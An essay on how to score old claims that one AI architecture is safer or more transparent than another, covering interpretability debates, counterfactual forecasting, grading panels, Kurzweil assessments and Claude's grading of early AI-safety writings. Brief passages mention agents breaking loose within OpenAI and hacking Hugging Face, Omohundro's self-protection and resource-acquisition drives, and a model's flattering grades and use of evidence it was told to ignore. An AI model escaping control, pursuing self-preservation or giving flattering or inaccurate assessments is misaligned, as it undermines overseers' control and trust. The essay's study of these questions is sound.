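On this view, many of AI's most useful methods are among its least transparent. Muehlhauser thought that safety-critical systems, and AGI above all, should put reliability before capability. He therefore called for disproportionate investment both in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. People tend to forget the second half of this advice, which includes research into how neural networks work. Successes in that research therefore count for him rather than against him.

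Muehlhauser also wrote that a logic-based program with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was not sure that this would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of something. In a footnote, he added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. He also wondered how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the quality of the tools people use to inspect it.

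Another reader thought that readable code could even do harm, because reviewers see a name in the code and assume they know what that part is for. A programmer may have written it to calculate one thing, which it does correctly, but somebody may later have used it for two others, which it occasionally gets badly wrong. Reviewers who trust the name may not test for this. He concluded that they would do better without the code. That goes too far, as quicksort shows, but his comment proves that people could see the problem with names in 2013, long before anyone knew which kind of AI would succeed.

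A scorer should treat Muehlhauser's doubts as part of his claim. His full claim is that small logic-based programs are easier to understand than typical neural networks, but that nobody knows whether this holds for very large systems.

### Whether opacity comes from the method or the task

Critics of the common view accept that today's neural networks are hard to understand, but doubt that the alternatives would be much better. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) had already questioned the frequent claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable while deep neural networks are not. It also pointed out that some people call a system "interpretable" if a person can follow how it works, and others if someone can explain its answers afterwards.

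Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that logical and probabilistic models seem interpretable mostly because of their labels. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Anybody can read the diagram, but the mathematics doesn't use the words, and the same diagram could describe how the season affects someone's bedroom temperature and exercise, and through them their sleep and the next day's work. If we replace the words with random strings, we have to work out what each node stands for, just as we do with a neuron in a neural network, and Wentworth thinks we are no better at it for the diagram than for the network.

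In a reply to his post, one reader accepted the point but called the title too strong, because size matters too. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is obviously easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the methods need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is obviously easier. The reader suggested a more defensible title, saying that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

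Another critic observed that the builder of a Bayesian network knows from the start what procedure it uses to draw conclusions. Someone who discovered that a neural network was running this procedure on a huge hidden Bayesian network would learn a great deal about the neural network, even without knowing what the nodes meant. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on labels.

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, whose title refers to Yudkowsky's phrase for neural networks, 1a3orn (2023) argued that language models are hard to understand because of their task, which is predicting text. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so a model that predicts their writing well has to represent all of it. 1a3orn predicted with high confidence that "any ML model that can reach the perplexity levels of Transformers" would also be very hard to understand at first. Perplexity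 measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

This prediction is more precise than most because it specifies a level of capability, but it still needs a test of how hard a model is to understand. More importantly, no logic-based program or Bayesian network predicts text nearly as well as a transformer, so the prediction can't be tested on the systems in dispute. 1a3orn also argued that neural networks are by far the easiest to understand of all the ways we know general intelligence can be built, since brains work by irregular bursts of firing. That may be true, but it leaves out every method that nobody has yet made to work.

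In 2025 another writer on LessWrong put the argument as a dilemma. An AGI has to know many facts, such as that tyres are usually black. If programmers type them all in, the program will be too long for anyone to understand. If the AGI learns them itself, its learning procedure may be short and clear, but so was that of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Knowing that node 484,280,985 of an enormous Bayesian network affects node 687,664,334 with a strength of 0.034 would not help anyone understand what the AGI had learned.

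One answer to this was that engineers get secure software by restricting how they write it, not by trying to prove afterwards that an arbitrary program is secure. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that will certainly stop, but there are finished programs for which nobody can tell whether they will. Another answer was that we don't need to read everything an AI knows if we can read its goals. But a goal such as protecting people has to refer to the AI's representation of people, which is in the part we can't read.

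The critics have the better argument about knowledge, because any system that knows as much as GPT-4 will be enormous, and most of its contents will have no reliable labels. Their argument about reasoning is weaker, because a designer who chooses the reasoning procedure in advance has less to discover later. Nobody knows how much safer this would make a system as capable as today's best.

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, can provide evidence about one side of the comparison, the architecture that was built. 1a3orn mentions neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and an edit that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2025 Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced some of the steps a model takes to answer questions. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see the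 model arrive at Texas and then at Austin. They got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Such work shows that neural networks are less opaque than people once feared, but not how readable an equally capable logic-based system would have been. It could settle the comparison only by succeeding completely, because no rival could be much more transparent than a neural network that people could read in full.

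Comparisons between two kinds of neural network are more useful here. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, also from 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all the weights set to zero. The parts of the network that handled a simple task were roughly sixteen times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. So how a model is built affects how readable it is, even when the task and capability stay the same. The task therefore can't be the whole explanation. But these models took far more compute to train than ordinary ones, and both kinds were neural networks.

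### If the safer architecture could never have worked

A reader of MIRI's 2013 post asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough. Others have since objected that it is no use calling logic-based AI safer than neural networks if logic-based AI never had a chance of working. 1a3orn gives some evidence that it didn't, but says this is not proof. Every intelligent animal has a brain made of vast numbers of simple connected units, and engineers spent decades on specialised programs that simple neural networks then overtook within a few years.

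Defenders reply that people chose to neglect the alternatives. They argue that if neural networks will probably kill everyone and logic-based programs probably won't, people could agree to use the method that works less well. The call for disproportionate investment relies on the same idea, since methods that companies already want to buy don't need special funding.

To judge this reply, we have to know how hard people tried to build logic-based AI. Suppose it could have reached general intelligence with enough effort. The probability that it would still have failed so far might be 0.9 if it received little money and 0.3 if it received a lot. If it could never have worked, failure was certain. An observer who started out 50 per cent confident that it could have worked should therefore drop to 47 per cent if it was neglected, but to 23 per cent if it had a fair trial.

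Hand-written rules had something like a fair trial. Companies spent heavily on them in the 1980s, and a project called Cyc has spent decades recording common knowledge in logical form. It is harder to say the same of very large probabilistic models that learn their own structure. The defence that an architecture never had a fair trial is therefore weak for hand-written rules and better for these models, although the models' nodes would have no labels.

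Even a small chance of success can justify some investment. If extra money had a 5 per cent chance of making a transparent method competitive, and people would then have used it and halved the risk of catastrophe, the money would have cut the risk by a fortieth on average. Whether that justifies the spending depends on the amount spent and the size of the risk. But someone who recommends an architecture that cannot work has still made a mistake. A scorer should record it under the claim that the architecture would succeed, and still treat the safety claim as void.

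### Brain emulation as a void claim

Bostrom's claim that brain emulation would be a safer route to AGI is also void, because nobody has emulated a human brain, whereas logic-based programs at least exist in small versions. We can't check whether emulations would share our values or lead to a slower takeoff, so neither Bostrom nor his critics should get credit yet.

Because Bostrom's claim is void, the scorer should leave it out of the average and list it separately, so that it can be scored if somebody ever builds an emulation. A scorer who gave it any Brier score, even one that treated it as half right, would be making the number up.

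Even without building an emulation, we can say a little about how transparent one would be. Muehlhauser expected neuroscience to advance a good deal before anyone built one, and thought a working emulation would speed it up further. But he noted that if we could build one today, it would be mostly a black box. We could search every bit of it on a computer, but it would be a perfect copy of something we don't understand. So someone who prefers emulation to neural networks probably needs a reason other than transparency.

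### Small comparisons and rules for counterfactuals

When one architecture was never built, scorers can sometimes build and test a small version of it. A bank could build its mortgage software both as a Bayesian network and as a neural network, and adjust them until they predict defaults equally well. An experimenter could then plant the same flaw in both, such as reliance on old addresses, and give each version to forty auditors for a day. If thirty find the flaw in the Bayesian network and twelve find it in the neural network, the Bayesian network is more transparent for that job.

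The experimenter could then replace the labels with random strings. If only thirteen auditors now find the flaw in the Bayesian network, Wentworth is right about the labels. The experimenter could also repeat the test with ten and then a hundred times as many variables, to see whether the difference shrinks as Muehlhauser suspected it might.

A researcher in automatic program generation told Wentworth that some readable alternatives already existed. One generated program had matched the best models of its day at predicting text one character at a time. When someone asked whether such methods had kept up with the leading models, he did not know of any that had. Small comparisons usually give only weak evidence about whether an advantage would survive in an AGI. Suppose the auditors' result has a probability of 0.9 if the advantage would survive and 0.7 if it would not. The likelihood ratio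 is then 1.3, which raises an observer's probability that the advantage would survive from 50 to 56 per cent.

Political scientists have a similar problem when they ask whether a war would have happened if an assassin had missed. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for such questions in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). This section applies those criteria to the claim "If funders had backed logic-based AI instead of neural networks from 1990, today's best AI would be easier to understand."

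- *Clarity.* The claim must specify what changes and what follows. "Easier to understand" needs a test, such as the one with the auditors.
- *Logical consistency.* The assumptions must be compatible with one another. Someone who assumes that the programs became as capable as GPT-4 can't also assume that they stayed small, unless they explain how.
- *Historical consistency.* The claim should alter as few known facts as possible. It is better to imagine different grants than a world in which neural networks don't work.
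- *Theoretical consistency.* The steps from cause to effect should agree with well-established theory, for instance about what logic-based programs can compute in a reasonable time.
- *Statistical consistency.* They should also agree with well-established statistical patterns, such as how often large software projects get out of hand.
- *Projectability.* The steps should imply something that people can check in the real world. If readable rules make flaws easier to find, this should already be true of the rule-based programs in use.

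Projectability is the most useful criterion here because a scorer can use it to choose which small comparisons to run. The other criteria mostly rule out careless claims. They don't produce a probability, and a supporter and an opponent of logic-based AI could each write a history that satisfies all six criteria.

### Tournaments in simulated worlds

Another approach is to find out who is good at judging what would have happened. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme to do this. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that organisations constantly draw lessons from claims about what would have worked, although hardly any research had measured how accurate such claims are. IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations because a simulation, unlike history, can be rerun with one thing changed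 to see what happens.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded competition of this kind. Teams of three spent twelve hours over six days answering 18 what-if questions about simulated games such as Stratego. Each member studied the background, built a model of at least five causes, and made a forecast. The team then discussed its disagreements, and the members revised their forecasts.

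Averaging each person's earlier forecasts with the final ones was the best way of combining the answers, and it improved the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the factual outcomes made the score slightly worse, by 0.0019. If that result isn't due to chance, knowing a lot about what happened does not make someone a good judge of what would have happened otherwise. But the differences are tiny, and the poster doesn't report whether they are statistically significant.

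Other researchers have built simulated worlds for related purposes. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues took part in a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that tested social scientists on four artificial societies whose causal rules were hidden from them. They describe the project in *Does big data serve policy?* (2022). *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities and fight wars. Forecasters read a report on the state of the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen later. For what-if questions, the researchers copy the saved game, give one civilisation a different government or 500 gold, and let the copy run.

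The researchers report that all nine language models in their main comparison made small average gains on these what-if questions. On ordinary questions about the game, the best of the nine, GPT-5.1, had an average Brier score of 0.220, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. The average for all nine was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, which is worse than always answering 0.5. Newer models may do better, but these forecasts lost their value within 210 turns, even in a game with fixed rules. A claim about how AI would have developed since 1990 is probably harder to get right, because it covers decades of decisions by real people.

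Lee and colleagues also suggest running the same world many times with different random events, which is impossible with real history. Researchers could then compare a forecast of 70 per cent with how often the event occurred, instead of with a single lucky or unlucky outcome. However, Lee and colleagues warn that skill in Freeciv may not carry over to worlds with human-like opponents.

A simulation can't show how safe powerful logic-based AI would be, because the programmer would have to decide how safely it behaves in order to write the simulation. It can still test how well people forecast. A funder might reasonably listen more to people who do well in such tournaments, provided somebody first shows that their skill extends to questions about technology.

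### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a method for scoring forecasts on questions that nobody can ever settle. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that do not communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other group, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

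Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers is meant to encourage accuracy, because if the others are trying to find the truth, the best way to predict them is to look for it too. But they might all settle on a lazy answer instead. For example, three forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century could all answer zero and share the prize. If two of them know that the third always works carefully, and expect careful work to lead everyone to much the same answer, they do best by working carefully too.

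In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster wants both to be right and to match the others. Her best answer is an average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say, weighted by how much she cares about each aim. If everyone has unbiased information, the two numbers are the same. But suppose she believes a transparent architecture has a 30 per cent chance of being safer, expects the others to say 50 per cent, and cares equally about both aims. She will then answer 40 per cent, even though nobody in the tournament believes that figure.

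Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast things such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases at the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching the forecasts of a panel of exceptionally accurate forecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The median standardised error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which took account of people's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the control group.

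The researchers then used the method on questions that could not be settled. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020, and how many under each of 13 policies. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement).

Forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong. These forecasters' median estimate for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was almost 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders studied were often less strict than the one the forecasters were asked about. Later research broadly supported their judgements on some other policies, including bans on large gatherings. In an anonymous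 survey, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported estimates that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15 per cent on average.

The paper is a preprint that had not been formally peer reviewed, but it contains a good lesson about wording questions. Forecasters asked how likely a major AI accident is if governments require transparent methods may reason that governments would do so only after a series of frightening accidents. They may then give a high probability even if they think the methods would help. Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking people to assume that a policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same. For example, a panel could estimate the chance of an AI accident that kills a thousand people by 2040, first as things stand and then assuming that leading developers must spend half their research budget on transparent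 methods from tomorrow. The difference between the two estimates is the expected effect of the policy.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for questions about human extinction, which are even harder to settle. The method is less suitable for claims about the past. Even if two panels estimating how safe logic-based AI would have been never speak to each other, all their members know that neural networks won, and most will have read the same few essays. Hindsight bias would push both panels in the same direction, and the scoring rule would reward them for agreeing.

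## Grading the claim and counting the misses

Even when a claim has fixed wording and a resolution criterion, somebody has to decide whether it came true. That is easy for "It will rain in Leeds on Friday" but harder for "By 2020, most large warehouses will rely on rule-based robots," because honest people can disagree about which warehouses are large and what counts as relying on a robot. The people who grade old claims usually also choose which claims to grade, and that choice can affect an author's record more than any single grade.

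### Rules for a grading panel

Suppose a panel is about to grade forty old claims about warehouse robots. An organiser who won't grade collects the claims, removes the authors' names and writes down how the panel should read each one. The panel members then grade the claims separately, each in a different random order, so that the same claims don't always come last, when everyone is tired.

Hiding claimants' names from the graders helps because graders may favour friends over opponents. It works badly for famous claims, since anyone who follows the subject knows who complained about "giant, inscrutable matrices". The organiser can at least ask the graders afterwards to guess who made each claim, and check whether the claims they recognised got higher or lower marks than the rest.

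An example in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) illustrates why the organiser should fix the readings first. It concerns John Searle's Chinese Room, a 1980 thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a computer running a program wouldn't understand anything either. His argument is not a prediction, but the paper extracts one from the intuition behind it: if one team builds an AI from brain-like components and another uses standard programming on a computer, the first team is more likely to succeed, other things being equal.

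In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this. Neural networks have since succeeded, and people often describe them as brain-like, so a grader who had only the phrase "brain-like components" could easily score the claim as a hit. That would probably be a mistake, because those networks are software on ordinary computers, not brain-like components in the sense that Searle's argument needs.

The panel needs at least these marks:

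- *True* or *false*, if the condition held and the resolution criterion gives an answer.
- *Void*, if the condition never held.
- *Too vague*, if sensible readers at the time could have taken the claim in ways that lead to different answers.

The panel should publish how many claims got each mark. Authors can't help it if nobody builds the comparator, but they could have written a vague claim more clearly. If the panel quietly drops vague claims, authors can improve their records by writing vaguely.

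The panel should also report how often its members agreed, and how often they would have agreed by chance. Suppose two graders each mark six of twenty claims true, and they give the same mark to fourteen of the twenty. That is 70 per cent agreement, which sounds respectable. But two people who each handed out six "trues" at random would agree on about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

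kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means the graders agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. In this example, nine claims got a "true" from at least one grader, but only three got it from both, so the other six hits rest on one grader's opinion.

### How twenty vague claims produce six hits

Suppose a writer has published twenty vague claims about which AI architectures will cause trouble, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being called a hit by a sympathetic reader after some later event. The writer can expect 20 × 0.3 = 6 hits without knowing anything about AI. If the claims are independent, the chance of getting no hits is 0.7²⁰, which is less than one in a thousand.

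Admirers may then publish a list of the six hits. Suppose a writer with insight would score a hit on half of such claims, and a writer without it on 30 per cent. Each hit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 in favour of insight, so six independent hits multiply the odds by about 21. A reader who started at even odds and saw only this list would become 96 per cent confident that the writer has insight.

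But each of the fourteen misses has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The full record of six hits and fourteen misses multiplies the odds by 0.19, which lowers the reader's confidence from 50 to 16 per cent. Only the denominator, the number of claims the writer made, differs between the two cases.

Choosing how to read a claim after the event makes this worse. If each claim has three possible readings, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of fitting what happened, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The ignorant writer can now expect about thirteen hits out of twenty.

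Misses are hard to find because people rarely keep lists of forgotten claims. The organiser can best find them by choosing a body of text before looking for hits, such as one book or everything an author posted in a given year, and grading every claim in it.

### Kurzweil's predictions and their graders

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, suits this method. It contains predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. Armstrong divided those for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine of the eighteen people who volunteered to help graded the statements in random order, marking each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide.

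Armstrong published the graders' instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil*. They had to imagine a reader in 1999 and ask whether believing the prediction would have helped that reader, and they could not give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous statements. Armstrong's example was "Two mighty towers will fall," which seems to describe the attacks of 11 September 2001 but would also fit the decline of two institutions or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, because he thought the book had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. This was generous, but he announced it beforehand and applied it to every statement.

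Kurzweil had already commissioned his own assessments. A second post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, compares them with the volunteers' results and with those from Youtopia, a website where other volunteers graded the same predictions.

| Graders | What they graded | At least weakly true | At least weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's first assessment | 108 predictions | 94% | 6% |
| Kurzweil's second assessment | 147 predictions | 86% | 14% |
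| Armstrong alone | 10 statements chosen at random | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements, 531 marks | 43% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements, 204 marks | 30% | 57% |

Armstrong and his co-authors give the nine volunteers' figure as 42 per cent, apparently because they added two rounded percentages. The actual figure is 228 marks out of 531, or 43 per cent. The volunteers could not decide in 58 cases, and leaving these out would raise the figure to 48 per cent. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying about a third of the marks, but counting every volunteer equally changed the results by only about one percentage point. The Youtopia figures are less reliable, because the graders there chose which statements to mark and were not told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours.

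Some of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' may come from honest disagreement about what words mean. One reader discussing the results noticed that Kurzweil seemed to use "common" for anything a customer could buy. Another suggested that graders might not know about the latest technology, while Kurzweil might overestimate how widespread it was. But the gap was more than 40 percentage points, and Kurzweil had more reason than the volunteers to read his own statements kindly.

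The assessments differed on how many predictions the book made. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One grader marked the first false and the second true, then wondered whether the second deserved a point. Authors could raise their average score by adding such safe predictions. Another reader pointed out that someone could also make a thousand predictions about computer speed in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together.

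It's also hard to say whether 43 per cent is good. Armstrong and his co-authors found it impressive because many of the statements were specific, but they admitted that this is very hard to judge in hindsight. Their graders followed a rule not to penalise trivial predictions, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true. One reader remembered being in high school and marking which predictions seemed believable in the margins of Kurzweil's book. Those notes would be an ideal baseline, because the reader didn't yet know what would happen. Another reader proposed comparing Kurzweil with a psychic whose 1998 book predicted, among other things, how much memory the average computer would have in 2008. Arb Research has since graded the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which at least allows comparison between futurists.

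Armstrong later divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements. According to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), these did considerably worse than the predictions for 2009, and more than half were strongly wrong. This time Armstrong also published how much the graders' marks varied for each statement and how many graders could not decide. This was an improvement because his five-point scale put "cannot decide" in the middle, so a statement that half the graders called true and half called false would have the same average as one that none of them could decide on.

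Kurzweil's list for 2019 included a claim about which AI architectures would succeed: "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use." (Genetic algorithms imitate evolution by selecting and recombining candidate solutions.) A reader thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed this, even allowing for the mistake about genetic algorithms. Kurzweil could get a miss, half a point or full marks, depending on whether the grader splits the sentence and how much of it the grader remembers. The sentence doesn't mention safety, so none of these marks would measure whether he was right about it.

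In 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development that they had helped write the year before. Like Kurzweil, they were grading their own work, but their scenario attached numbers to dates. If a company's revenue is forecast to reach 100 billion dollars by a certain month, anyone can look up the real figure and see how far off the forecast was. Claims about which architecture is safer are much harder to grade, because there is no published figure for how many accidents a company's robots would have caused if it had built them differently. People who make these claims also usually say only which system is safer, not by how much, so a grader cannot give partial credit for being close.

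### Grading an argument instead of a list

Most claims about AI architectures are parts of arguments, and the 2014 paper also tried to grade some of those arguments. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in his 1965 paper "Alchemy and AI". Armstrong and his co-authors found him remarkably accurate about why computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and right that the optimism of the time would fade. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near their limit, and that the way to build intelligent machines was with "non-digital automata". When he later said he had never called the achievements of AI impossible, the authors saw "no reason to pay attention to later re-interpretations", and they were right to grade what he wrote in 1965.

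They also separated weak and strong versions of the same argument. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AIs of many different designs would develop certain drives, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The weak version is that an AI could develop these drives even if nobody programmed them in, which they considered nearly certain. The strong version is that an AI very probably would develop them, which they thought depended on extra assumptions. For example, AIs would have to differ from the many people who show little interest in power or self-improvement. A grader who doesn't separate the versions may see one AI protect itself and give Omohundro credit for the strong claim.

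These were careful judgements, but the people making them knew the outcomes and had chosen five predictions for being famous. Famous predictions are a poor sample, since people remember the ones that came true spectacularly or failed embarrassingly. Large collections can be unbalanced too. Muehlhauser (2016) looked at one set of forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70 per cent came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

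The graders can also make mistakes. The 2014 paper repeats an earlier finding by Armstrong and Sotala that experts' predictions about when AI would arrive looked no different from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) attributes this finding to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and both Armstrong and Sotala agree. The correction removes one reason to think their expertise is useless, though it doesn't prove that experts predict well. Finding the mistake required going back to the data, which is a good reason for any panel to publish its mark for each claim.

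### Claude grades the early warnings

Luke Muehlhauser tried a much quicker method in August 2026. After OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he wondered how well the early AI safety community had foreseen such things. He gave four documents from before 2015 to Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5, language models made by Anthropic, and published their assessments with a short summary of his own for each:

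- Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk, drafted in 2006, was mostly right about the shape of the problem and mostly wrong about the shape of the technology.
- Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) described some drives that people have now observed, although today's AIs are not built as he expected.
- Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, drafted in 2013, got the same verdict as Yudkowsky's chapter.
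- In a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, Claude judged Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room.

Muehlhauser asked Claude roughly how accurate or prescient each document seemed, and which of its claims were most clearly false or overconfident. He then told it to look for and correct problems in its findings, and to tidy up the format. He says he did not otherwise steer it and hasn't vetted the assessments, so no human checked them before he published them.

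It was sensible to ask the models for errors as well as successes, and their answers listed large errors. The exercise is also easy to repeat, so anyone who distrusts the answers can change the prompt and try again. But as a way to credit authors, it has most of the faults a grading panel tries to avoid.

Muehlhauser chose the documents after a dramatic event that seemed to confirm them. He called them significant, but later events often make early writings significant. If another forty documents from those years gave equally confident warnings about something else, four good verdicts would mean much less. He also included no rival authors. A sceptic who wrote in 2008 that AI would stay harmless for decades, or an engineer who worried about the security of ordinary software, might have done better or worse on the same questions. Without such a comparison, the verdict "mostly right about the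 problem" could apply to nearly everyone who worried about computers.

Muehlhauser and Amodei had a stake in the results. Both took part in the 2013 conversation, and Amodei now runs the company that makes Claude. Nothing suggests that this changed a verdict, but it would have been easy to add a model from another company and a document by someone unconnected to either man.

The verdicts also combine claims that need separate marks. Armstrong and his co-authors had already called the weak version of Omohundro's argument nearly certain in 2014. People have now observed some of the drives, which fits the weak version but doesn't settle the strong one. To test the strong version, a grader would need to know how many AIs had the opportunity to show such drives and didn't.

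For claims about architecture, the half of the verdict about technology may matter more. Someone can correctly predict that AIs will evade their overseers but be wrong about how people will build those AIs. They deserve credit for the warning, but if they also said that a certain design would be safer, they were probably comparing systems that nobody built, which would make that claim void. Claude could not mark claims as void because it was asked only what was accurate and what was false.

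### Whether a model can judge as if it did not know

Hindsight can bias a language model's grading, even though the model has no career to protect and can read a long book in a minute. Claude, for example, has almost certainly read about what happened to AI since 2006. It has probably also read many opinions of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so removing their names from the documents would do little to make its grading impartial.

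In an informal test, a LessWrong user took someone else's prompt asking for an evaluation of Yudkowsky's main predictions, based on technical developments as of 29 March 2023. The user replaced Yudkowsky's name with that of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing deep learning, and gave the prompt to an earlier version of Claude. It rated Marcus's predictions "Mostly True". The user suspected that Claude tends to say nice things about people, and thought this was worth controlling for.

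The same answer has a less obvious problem. The prompt set a date in March 2023, but Claude supported its verdict by saying that many of Marcus's points still held as of its last update in April 2024, so it used thirteen months of evidence it was supposed to ignore. This is one answer from an old model, and newer models may follow such instructions better. But people also struggle to disregard an outcome when told to, and a model can mention the right date while still relying on what it learned later.

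People who test language models as forecasters can avoid the difficulty by asking about events after the model's training data ends, or about a simulated game whose ending isn't in that data. Neither method works for a chapter from 2006. Testers could in principle use a model trained only on text from before 2006 to assess how the chapter looked at the time, but that model would have far less training data and its assessment of an argument about AI would probably be poor.

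Researchers could at least measure the bias by adapting Fischhoff's experiment. They might take a hundred obscure proposals from old AI conferences, whose outcomes the model can't identify. They would tell one copy of the model that a proposal succeeded and another that it failed, and ask both to grade the reasoning as it stood at the time. If the first copy gives an average of seven out of ten and the second gives five, the two-point difference comes from the outcome each was told. The researchers could then test which instructions reduce the difference. The bias might still be larger for the famous documents, because the model was trained on so much more text about them.

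Anyone who wants to use a model as a grader should check it for flattery as well. Suppose a model calls 90 per cent of good documents "mostly right", but also 80 per cent of bad ones. Its praise has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which would raise a reader's confidence that a document is good from 50 to only 53 per cent. The reader could find a model's real percentages by giving it documents that a human panel has already marked.

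For now, language models are more useful for finding claims than for grading them. A model can read everything an author wrote in ten years and list each sentence that looks like a prediction, including those the author's admirers and critics have forgotten. People can check the list against the text. The list would also supply the denominator, the total number of predictions, which is the most tedious part of the work and the part human graders most often skip.

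### Credit for warnings and reassurances

Selective credit favors people who give warnings. A LessWrong user complained that when someone is right about one danger, people treat them as an oracle and forget the dangers they were wrong about. The user quoted a computer security writer's cynical conclusion that listing everything that could possibly go wrong is a good strategy, because people will admire you when half of it happens. Someone who correctly says that a danger is unimportant gets no such admiration, because this seems obvious afterwards.

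*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reviews, in September 2026, what had changed in the year since the publication of a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. The changes it lists include an AI with the hacking ability of a nation state and the agents that broke loose within OpenAI. These events are important, and authors are entitled to point out what fits their argument. But a list that starts from the year's alarming news will contain few misses, so a grader should start from the claims in the book and check what happened to each one.

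Reassurances can be forgotten just as easily. A MIRI employee recalled an old promise that laboratories would isolate advanced AI, but he attributed it only to "people", so it is hard to hold against anyone. Warnings often appear in books under an author's name, while reassurances tend to be made in conversation or in brief remarks to journalists. Somebody who wants to grade both sides has to search deliberately for reassurances from the same years and on the same questions as the warnings.

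Some people do admit their mistakes. After attending a 2015 conference on doing good effectively, a journalist wrote that fear of a technology that didn't yet exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. In 2026 he wrote that he had been obviously wrong not to take AI seriously, and tried to work out why. He had assumed, for instance, that insurers and mainstream computer scientists would have spoken up if the matter were important. Identifying the assumption is more useful than an apology alone, because other people can check whether they rely on it too.

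He also concluded that he should put much more trust in the community that had predicted powerful AI, and cited two members whose forecasts for 2025 had been very accurate. Those forecasts are good evidence about the two forecasters but much weaker evidence about the rest of the community, which he said himself disagrees about a great deal. They also don't show which architecture is safer. He now works for an organisation that investigated risks from AI and employs members of that community, so he may know its successes better than its failures.

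Sceptics also choose their evidence, often by repeating a few embarrassing predictions from the early days of AI. Muehlhauser looked up the originals. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and in jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. Marvin Minsky is supposed to have promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The quote comes from a 1970 magazine article that got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Minsky denied saying it.

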